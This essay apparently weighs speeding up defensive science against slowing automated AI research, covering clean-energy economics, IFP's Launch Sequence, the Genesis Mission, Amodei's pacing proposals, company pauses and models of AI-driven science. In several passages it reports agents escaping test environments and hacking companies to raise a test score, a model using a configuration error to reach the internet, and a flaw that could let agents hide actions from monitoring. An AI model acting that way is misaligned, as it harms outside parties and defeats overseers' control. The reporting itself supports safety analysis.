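Economists have studied this question most closely for clean energy. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues model an economy in which scientists choose between improving clean and dirty technologies. Scientists choose whichever is more profitable to improve, usually the technology that is already more advanced and has the larger market. If dirty technology starts ahead, they therefore keep improving it unless policy intervenes. A carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can redirect them. If clean products are good enough replacements for dirty ones, these policies can be temporary, because clean research eventually becomes more profitable.

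Philippe Aghion and colleagues tested this idea on car patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid engines, and less conventional engine technology. Firms with many past patents on conventional engines also tended to file more of them. Prices can therefore change the direction of research, and an early change may last.

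Solar power shows how such a change can build on itself. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has dropped 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is about 11% of the original. Early buyers made panels cheaper for later buyers by paying high prices.

But clean energy is an easier case than protection from dangerous AI or engineered viruses. A fuel tax works because officials can tell petrol from electricity, whereas the same general AI model may do both protective and dangerous work. Clean cars also draw customers away from dirty ones, while a vaccine doesn't draw people away from releasing a virus, except perhaps by making them expect less success. The economic research therefore supports funding substitutes well but supports funding defences only indirectly. It also concerns changes over years or decades, while Forethought hopes to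 gain months.

AlphaFold is better evidence for investing in data. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traces it to Brookhaven National Laboratory, where scientists began a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures. That collection became the Protein Data Bank, on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold. The field also had a shared test, a competition called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have determined but not published, then compared the teams' predictions with the real structures. AlphaFold won decisively in 2020. Two years later DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experiments had determined.

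Forethought's first recommendation is to provide public data and an objective test, and both were enormously valuable to AlphaFold. But the collection of protein structures began in 1971, almost half a century before AlphaFold's victory, and the scientists who contributed to it were not trying to speed up AI. Many other scientific databases have had no comparable success. AlphaFold shows that good data can make a sudden advance possible, but it provides little evidence about whether a funder can choose a protective application and have it ready by a particular month.

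Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, comes closer to deliberately speeding up a defence. The government shaped the market for the vaccines, coordinated its agencies and streamlined regulation. According to IFP, developing the vaccine took nine months, less than a tenth of the normal time. The programme sped up deployment as well as discovery, and both are needed to shorten the exposure window. But it began when the virus was already killing people, and few governments would do as much about a danger that had not yet appeared. Sandberg makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. Both probably succeeded a decade or more sooner than they otherwise would have, but they were races for national security that took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

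It can also be hard to know which research to speed up. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation in designing a stealth bomber. Similarly, the chips that train today's AI models descend from chips for video games, and someone trying to steer AI in 2000 would probably not have started there.

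Sandberg finds prediction more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He considers prediction least reliable for general-purpose technologies. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets his conditions well. Experts know that a large quantum computer could break most current encryption and what sort of defence would work, and they can install it in advance. Better encryption also does almost nothing to help anyone build a quantum computer. AI safety meets his conditions much less well, though some of the work, such as protecting models from theft, is fairly easy to classify.

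### The Launch Sequence

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) turns these ideas into a list of projects that, according to IFP, America needs to prepare for advanced AI but will not build fast enough by default. Each project had to be unlikely to happen under existing commercial incentives and achievable, or at least fully set up, by 2030. One would use AI to rewrite critical open-source code and remove a common class of security flaw. Others would sequence genetic material on a large scale to detect new pathogens, or secure AI models against theft by hostile states. Another would directly copy the approach behind AlphaFold by building a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to train a model that finds new antibiotics.

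IFP does not expect speeding up defence to be enough everywhere. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers and can deploy repairs quickly. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, found one in SQLite, a very widely used database program, that only malicious actors had known about, and engineers fixed it before an attack. Deployment still takes work, because users must install a repair for each flaw, and Bengio and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

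Biology is harder because air disinfection and adaptable vaccines would spread slowly compared with the worst pandemics. IFP therefore also wants to keep some dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. It would have companies that make synthetic DNA check both the sequences and the customers. Such checks delay the danger while the defence catches up. In the earlier example, a three-month delay narrows the window as much as a three-month head start for the countermeasure, provided the head start has no spillover. Relying on differential acceleration alone gives up this option, which seems a mistake when defences are so slow to deploy.

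The Launch Sequence also includes projects meant mainly to speed up science, such as robotic laboratories for new materials. IFP thinks the original idea of differential technological development was incomplete because it dealt only with the risks of new technology and ignored the harm of going without it. IFP cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, a grantmaker in global health, that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Markets neglect these technologies for much the same reasons they neglect defences. But faster science and defence can compete for money and scientists, and the collection does not rank them.

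In January 2026 IFP invited new proposals, offering $10,000 for each one it publishes and help finding funders. IFP (2026) claims that funders such as the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative are putting more than $25 billion into AI for science and resilience to AI. That is far more than the roughly $100 million a year that, according to IFP's 2025 foreword, goes to technical research on AI misuse and misalignment. IFP does not say how much of the $25 billion will go to protection, and research into curing diseases could easily take most of it.

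Smaller efforts have built on Buterin's idea. According to 80,000 Hours, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found technology start-ups, created a programme for defensive technologies after his essay. In January 2026 Buterin said he would work on a complete set of open, secure and verifiable software and hardware, according to ForkLog. Hardware that outsiders can inspect would suit his philosophy because people could check it without trusting its maker.

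### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the largest public programme for AI in science, instead aims to double America's output of research and development, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). President Trump launched the programme in November 2025. More than 15 federal agencies will contribute money, data or facilities, and the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, supplies the computing platform.

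Some of Genesis's work is clearly protective. Several agencies will use AI to combine genetic, clinical and environmental data to detect unusual pathogens early, trace their origins and design countermeasures faster. Earlier detection and a better response could both shorten an exposure window. But this is only one of the 18 challenges in the White House's July announcement. Another would speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Most of the rest concern medicine, energy, materials and basic science, so Genesis mainly aims to speed up science in general.

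The spending so far is modest compared with the headline. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 large awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and puts the first year's total at 297 projects. One team will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, and another will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that scientists can train models on it, the approach that produced AlphaFold. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* cites a Science News report that the department will spend a total of $434 million on the programme in the first year. Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million, according to the department, but that figure includes computing credits and access to models as well as money.

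It is too early to judge the results, because most of the smaller projects will not finish until spring 2027. The Association of American Universities quotes a report in *Science* that all but one of the July winners received between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months of work. The exception is probably the largest of the first projects, a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply, which the Department of Energy announced at the same time.

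Before the July awards, IFP criticised Genesis for its lack of focus. The Department of Energy had 26 challenges and was also building a general platform for scientists, while the Manhattan Project, to which the government compared Genesis, had one goal. IFP wanted fewer priorities with measurable outcomes, such as the existing target of halving the operating costs of nuclear reactors. The same approach would help protective science. A goal like detecting biological threats early is hard to evaluate, but an agency could measure how many days pass between the first infections in a simulated outbreak and the alarm.

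Genesis may also draw money away from the kind of research that made AlphaFold possible. The president's budget request for 2027 included $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology at the Department of Energy. FedScoop reports that the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of its basic research, would get $7.1 billion, about $1.1 billion (13%) less than the year before. IFP warns the department against relying entirely on Genesis, because AlphaFold and the gene-editing method CRISPR both grew partly out of small, early investments not tied to any grand challenge.

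## The case for slowing AI that improves AI

Funding a vaccine or a pathogen sensor shortens the exposure window by making the defence available sooner. Another way to gain time is to delay the danger. People who favour this mostly want to slow automated AI research, not chemistry or virology. When AI systems build better AI systems, every science that uses them can speed up at the same time, leaving legislators and safety researchers less time to respond to each new result. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

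Slowing AI research delays the danger but doesn't by itself narrow the window. In the earlier example, doubling the speed of research shortened the window by a month and a half but brought the danger a year closer, and a slowdown would reverse both changes. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on how good the plans are for using the extra year, for instance to make deployment faster.

The risk of losing control of AI is a separate reason to slow down. AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems fully building their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if this becomes possible, it will matter much more how people secure these systems, monitor them and shape their behaviour.

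### What it would cost medicine and clean energy

A slowdown is easiest to defend if existing models can keep helping with cures and clean energy in the meantime. To some extent they can, since AlphaFold could stay in use and scientists are still exploring what today's general models can do. But Amodei's forecast of rapid cures presumably depends on models much better than today's, so slowing their development would delay some of those cures.

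How long slowing AI would delay cures depends on what is holding up medical research. If AI already proposes more promising drugs than hospitals can test, patients lose little when the next model arrives a year late, because its candidates would have had to wait for testing anyway. If good candidates are scarce, each trial starts a year later, so the cure also arrives a year later, however long the trial takes. Other industries can also hold up medical research. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large plants for liquefying helium.

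The claim is strongest for narrow scientific models, which developers could keep improving while general AI slowed. It is weaker for research agents, because the abilities that make them useful to a chemist also make them useful for building AI. Restricting how companies may use a new model would hold back science less than restricting whether they may build or release it.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but outside scientists would lose access to the best models while the companies kept using them to build better ones.

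### From an employees' letter to a speed limit

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. In the statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace AI development deliberately. They wrote that the world lacks these means, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

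In 2024, international scientists called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance, but nobody had made clear what meaningful approval would involve. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) responds to that call. It sets out the result of a workshop where 20 experts discussed what companies should do before AI takes over their research.

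Clymer and colleagues set out safeguards for two levels of AI ability. A company reaches the lower level when giving up AI agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. These measures have to work even if the agents try to subvert them.

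AI agents reach the higher level if they could rapidly (within a year, for example) improve AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do this with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By that point, companies should be telling their governments promptly about catastrophic risks, including those from systems they use only internally. Their security should be good enough to stop both spies and the AI itself from taking the software.

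None of these safeguards requires a company to slow down, and Clymer and colleagues call the two levels communication tools, "not triggers for action". But they write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If AI is on course to reach either level sooner than that, a company would have to wait to have the safeguards ready in time.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. He thought the idea made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, the next generation would be even more instructive, but also more dangerous to study. That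 makes it hard to say when a slowdown would do the most good, and it supports the employees' request to prepare the tools first.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, including at Anthropic. And in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

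His plan would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access to AI companies as employees have, so they could check whether each company keeps its safety commitments. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work this way. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

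Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and OpenAI followed. But the evaluators have less access than Amodei promised, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious shortcoming because Amodei relies on the evaluators to verify any later agreement about pace.

### How a waiting period would work

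On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on automated AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable models) to improve future AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a new generation of AI takes six months to build and then helps to build the next. A 14-day wait between generations lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If automation cut the building time to one month, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by almost half, and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. Even if building took no time, a 14-day wait would limit development to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while people do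 most of the work, and more as the cycle speeds up. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The rule would still leave some ways for AI to improve AI. Older models could keep doing AI research during the wait, and a company might improve a model in many small steps, none of which clearly counted as a new frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary hostile to Amodei's plan, adds that Anthropic exempts safety work. The exemption is reasonable, but because safety research can also improve capability, a loose definition of "safety" could defeat the rule's purpose.

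OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits based on ability instead of time. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be set mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, along with other tests. Perplexity is convenient because it changes smoothly as models improve. But companies would have to measure it on the same text in the same way, and a model's skill at predicting text does not reveal what the model will try to do.

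OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher, which others would slow down. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists this among the company's main goals, to help solve the problem of giving AI the right aims, while finding ways to keep people involved.

Some critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed an earlier open letter in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz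 objects that Amodei doesn't explain that belief, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump refused to slow AI after Amodei's September essay. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also cites the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each side could treat the other's opposition to slowing down as a reason to keep going.

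The fear of losing to a rival is reasonable. According to Olson and Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic wrote in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It also wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but an inspector cannot tell from outside whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

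Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down, but Freedom Bunker reports that he puts American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If only American companies slowed by a year or two, Chinese ones could catch up within that time. He would therefore keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and make American models harder to steal or copy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Those measures would help preserve the lead, but they would also make the Chinese government less inclined to sign an agreement.

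Axios describes the American companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone is better off if all slow down than if all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is then worthless without penalties. The companies' position may be slightly different, because a chief executive who believes that a race could end in disaster would rather slow down if everyone else did, and would race only for fear that others will. In that case, reliable inspection could be enough. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all publicly supported pacing in September, which fits the more hopeful reading. But public support is easy to give, and one large company that disagreed could undermine the arrangement.

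Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, considers an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. One argument for his view is that each company can hold back its own model when it finds a problem. But OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue more generally for speeding up good work instead. One willing team is enough to build a useful tool, whereas a slowdown fails as soon as one capable company carries on. Beneficial applications also attract broad coalitions, because nearly everyone can support them whatever their other priorities.

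This argument is strong against outsiders who try to stop an industry that wants to continue, but less persuasive when the leading companies and their employees ask for limits themselves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt may not have expected such requests in March 2025. The two approaches can also work together. Anthropic combines them when it keeps a new model out of capability research but lets it do safety work.

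Another objection is that slowing AI could concentrate power. Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but they could still keep the leaders in front. A law that slowed everyone except one government laboratory would be worse than no law, because sole access to advanced AI could help someone stage a coup.

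### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI stopped training more than once in 2026. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models meant for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then halted training and internal use of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents broke out through previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet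 access and resumed training on 1 October.

Eleven days were enough to find and repair serious weaknesses, which suggests that even a short pause is useful when a company has a specific problem to solve. But OpenAI itself decided when it was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

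Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models. It had less to lose from this than it might seem, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster.

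There is no sign that other companies stopped because OpenAI or Anthropic did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can interrupt its most important work for days or weeks and survive commercially, but they are poor evidence that several rivals could hold back for the year or two that Amodei wants.

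### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists collectively paused some of their research in the 1970s. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that the bacteria might spread new diseases. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

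Almost all scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous, but they still ruled out the most hazardous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. The pause did not prevent a biotechnology industry from growing up soon afterwards.

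Several things made the biologists' moratorium easier to keep. It covered a few experiments, lasted about seven months and led to a planned meeting, so everyone knew what they were waiting for. Few laboratories had the technique, and most depended on public funding, which gave the later rules some force. Hardly anyone had a product to sell. AI companies have customers and shareholders, and their governments see AI as a source of military strength. A ban on automated AI research would also interfere with the companies' main business.

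Even so, the moratorium governed only people willing to take part. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but during the 1970s it was building a huge secret programme to make them, and that programme later used genetic engineering. Asilomar made open science safer but could do nothing about a government that hid its work. An AI agreement without inspection would have the same weakness, and a secret AI project might gain a decisive lead.

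### Agreements by the end of November

The public agreements of late 2026 do not limit the speed of AI development. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help contain an accident and build trust between the officials who use it, but it does not require either country to slow down.

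State legislators who led the drafting of three AI safety laws have also tried persuasion. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to set a slower pace together until they make progress on safety. A binding federal limit would need Congress. Democrats take control of it in January 2027, according to Actualno, but the president, who has refused to slow AI, could veto any limit it passes. Amodei wants any federal law to let states impose stricter rules in most areas, in case Congress settles on a weak compromise.

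## How much AI is speeding up science so far

A law that limits the pace of AI research will take time to pass, and how much time there is depends partly on how much AI is already speeding up science. The other positions depend on this too. Amodei's rapid cures and the rush of new weapons and hard decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could both arrive within years if AI can speed up or bypass experiments, trials and regulatory approval, but neither will arrive soon if those steps still set the pace.

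Bottlenecks could delay a defence more than the danger it protects against, though, because an attacker has no trials to run or regulator to satisfy. That would lengthen the time people are exposed.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A project might take 100 weeks, with 90 spent on reading, coding and analysis and 10 on growing cells. If AI made the reading, coding and analysis instant but the cells grew no faster, the project would take 10 weeks, which is ten times faster. A smarter AI could not improve on that without cutting the time spent growing cells. If AI only doubled the speed of the reading, coding and analysis, the project would take 55 weeks, which is 1.8 times faster.

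Computer engineers use the same calculation, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster AI makes that share.

| Share of time affected | AI doubles the speed | AI makes it 10 times faster | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
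| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Karnofsky's worry about the last 1% applies to the right-hand column, where raising the share of the work that AI helps with from 90% to 99% makes research ten times faster again. In the left-hand column, the same change makes almost no difference. So while AI's help is modest, researchers gain most from AI that helps more with the steps it already assists. The steps it can't help with become the main limit later, once it does the rest almost instantly.

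The formula assumes that a project goes through the same steps as before. AI might also let scientists skip some experiments, or choose better ones so that fewer fail.

### What the economic models predict

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the economy as many tasks, each done by people or machines, where plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that lag behind become bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". In the American data, machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, and most growth has come from automating tasks. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

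Jones and Tonetti then use their model to project growth as research itself is gradually automated. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more, but the acceleration is very slow at first. In their baseline, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over the first twenty years. In 2060 it is 19% higher. They also try three assumptions about the distant future. One leads to infinite income, and another leads to a permanent slowdown because people keep doing a few tasks for ever. The results for the first 75 years are similar under all three.

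Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers will change. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they consider this the weakest part of their work. I would have a larger reservation about using their model as a forecast, but it has a narrower use.

The model shows what to expect if AI takes over tasks about as gradually as earlier machines did. The historical data behind it include nothing like an AI that takes over most research tasks within a few years.

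In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models a laboratory with a fixed budget and calculates how much faster AI could let it make progress in its field. The answer depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how well it performs them, and how much the least productive tasks limit overall progress. The table gives his upper limits for a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on things other than labour, roughly the American average. He assumes strong bottlenecks, as in Amdahl's law.

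| What AI does with unlimited skill | Most that progress could speed up |
|---|---|
| Half the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All of those, plus 25% of people's research tasks | 4 times |
| All of those, plus 90% of people's research tasks | 225 times |

The last figure is far above the tenfold limit in the earlier example because it assumes the laboratory reinvests the money it saves. The tasks still left to people used to take a fifteenth of the budget. Once everything else is instant and free, the work goes fifteen times faster, and the laboratory can also spend fifteen times as much on what remains, which speeds it up another fifteenfold. That second gain is realistic for work such as careful reading, because the laboratory can hire more readers, but not for a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

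A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however well it does the ones it already has. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than excellence at a few. Benjamin Jones supports his assumption about bottlenecks with an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found them everywhere. But that study looked at how teams of people combine their work, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. He also points out that computers do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

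Small speed-ups would still matter over a long period. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be nearly 50 times higher after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

### Which stages of research gain

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In drug discovery, the question might be how to block a faulty protein. The idea is a family of molecules that might block it, the design is a particular molecule, and the test is whether that molecule binds to the protein. They calculate the overall productivity of research by multiplying the productivity of the four stages.

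They think AI has helped most with design so far, especially where there are too many possibilities for people to search but plenty of data to learn from, as with AlphaFold. It has also helped, more subtly, by suggesting questions. In one study they describe, an algorithm altered defendants' mug shots to make them look more like people judges release before trial. Human viewers then noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller. Few researchers would have thought to ask whether a full face affects a judge's decision.

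Better design can partly make up for slow testing, because each test becomes more likely to succeed. If one candidate in ten works today and AI raises that to one in two, the same laboratory gets five times as many successes without running its tests any faster. The gain in this example can't exceed tenfold, because at that point every candidate works.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain necessary for perhaps ten years, particularly where data are scarce. Daron Acemoglu starts from a different assumption: he thinks AI is unlikely to change the scientific process much within a decade. He therefore leaves such changes out of his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over that period, so his low figure isn't evidence that AI will do little for science.

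### More papers, fewer topics

The numbers of papers, discoveries and usable technologies can grow at different rates. A paper only has to be published, while a discovery has to hold up when other people check it, and a technology has to work outside the laboratory at a price somebody will pay. Most of the large-scale evidence is about papers.

The biggest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a language model to identify research that used AI and applied it to about 41 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research team leaders more than a year sooner. Across science, however, AI use was associated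 with a roughly 5% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

Ambitious or well-funded scientists may simply be the first to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI helps a scientist. Most of the period also came before today's research agents. The narrowing is small but plausible, since AI works best on problems that already have a lot of data. That could be a drawback for protective science, where some of the most important questions are about disasters that have never happened.

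A randomised comparison would be much more convincing, but the one economists thought they had is unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a large company had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. Leading economists praised the paper, which seemed to measure what they wanted to know, although outsiders could not inspect its data. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal, so those percentages are not usable evidence.

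AI companies have also overstated their results. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers that the person who runs a website about the problems had missed. Finding them was useful, and such searches can save a researcher weeks in fields where the papers are scattered, but the model produced no new mathematics.

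### Experiments that AI chose

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins with machinery extracted from cells, rather than in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous record.

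The experiment improved a laboratory method, and the robots eased the usual bottleneck of testing many suggestions. But the task suited automation unusually well, because the team used a single protein that glows, so a machine could measure success quickly. People still handled some of the materials and improved the protocol, and both companies had a commercial interest in the result. The experiment shows that AI can speed up research when tests are quick, small and easy to score, but most of medicine doesn't meet those conditions.

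Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports an example with far fewer tests. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two from the literature, and Google's AI co-scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration. Agrawal and colleagues' model allows for this kind of gain from better design. With only five drugs, though, chance could explain much of the difference, and tests on cells don't show that the drugs would help patients.

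In another of the company's examples, the microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked his unpublished explanation first among five hypotheses. Having that hypothesis at the start could have saved his team years of pursuing wrong explanations, but someone would still have had to run experiments to show which of the five was right.

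### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics doesn't depend on lab experiments, so AI should speed it up sooner than most sciences. In February 2026, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, so that no model could have seen the answers. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six within the week allowed.

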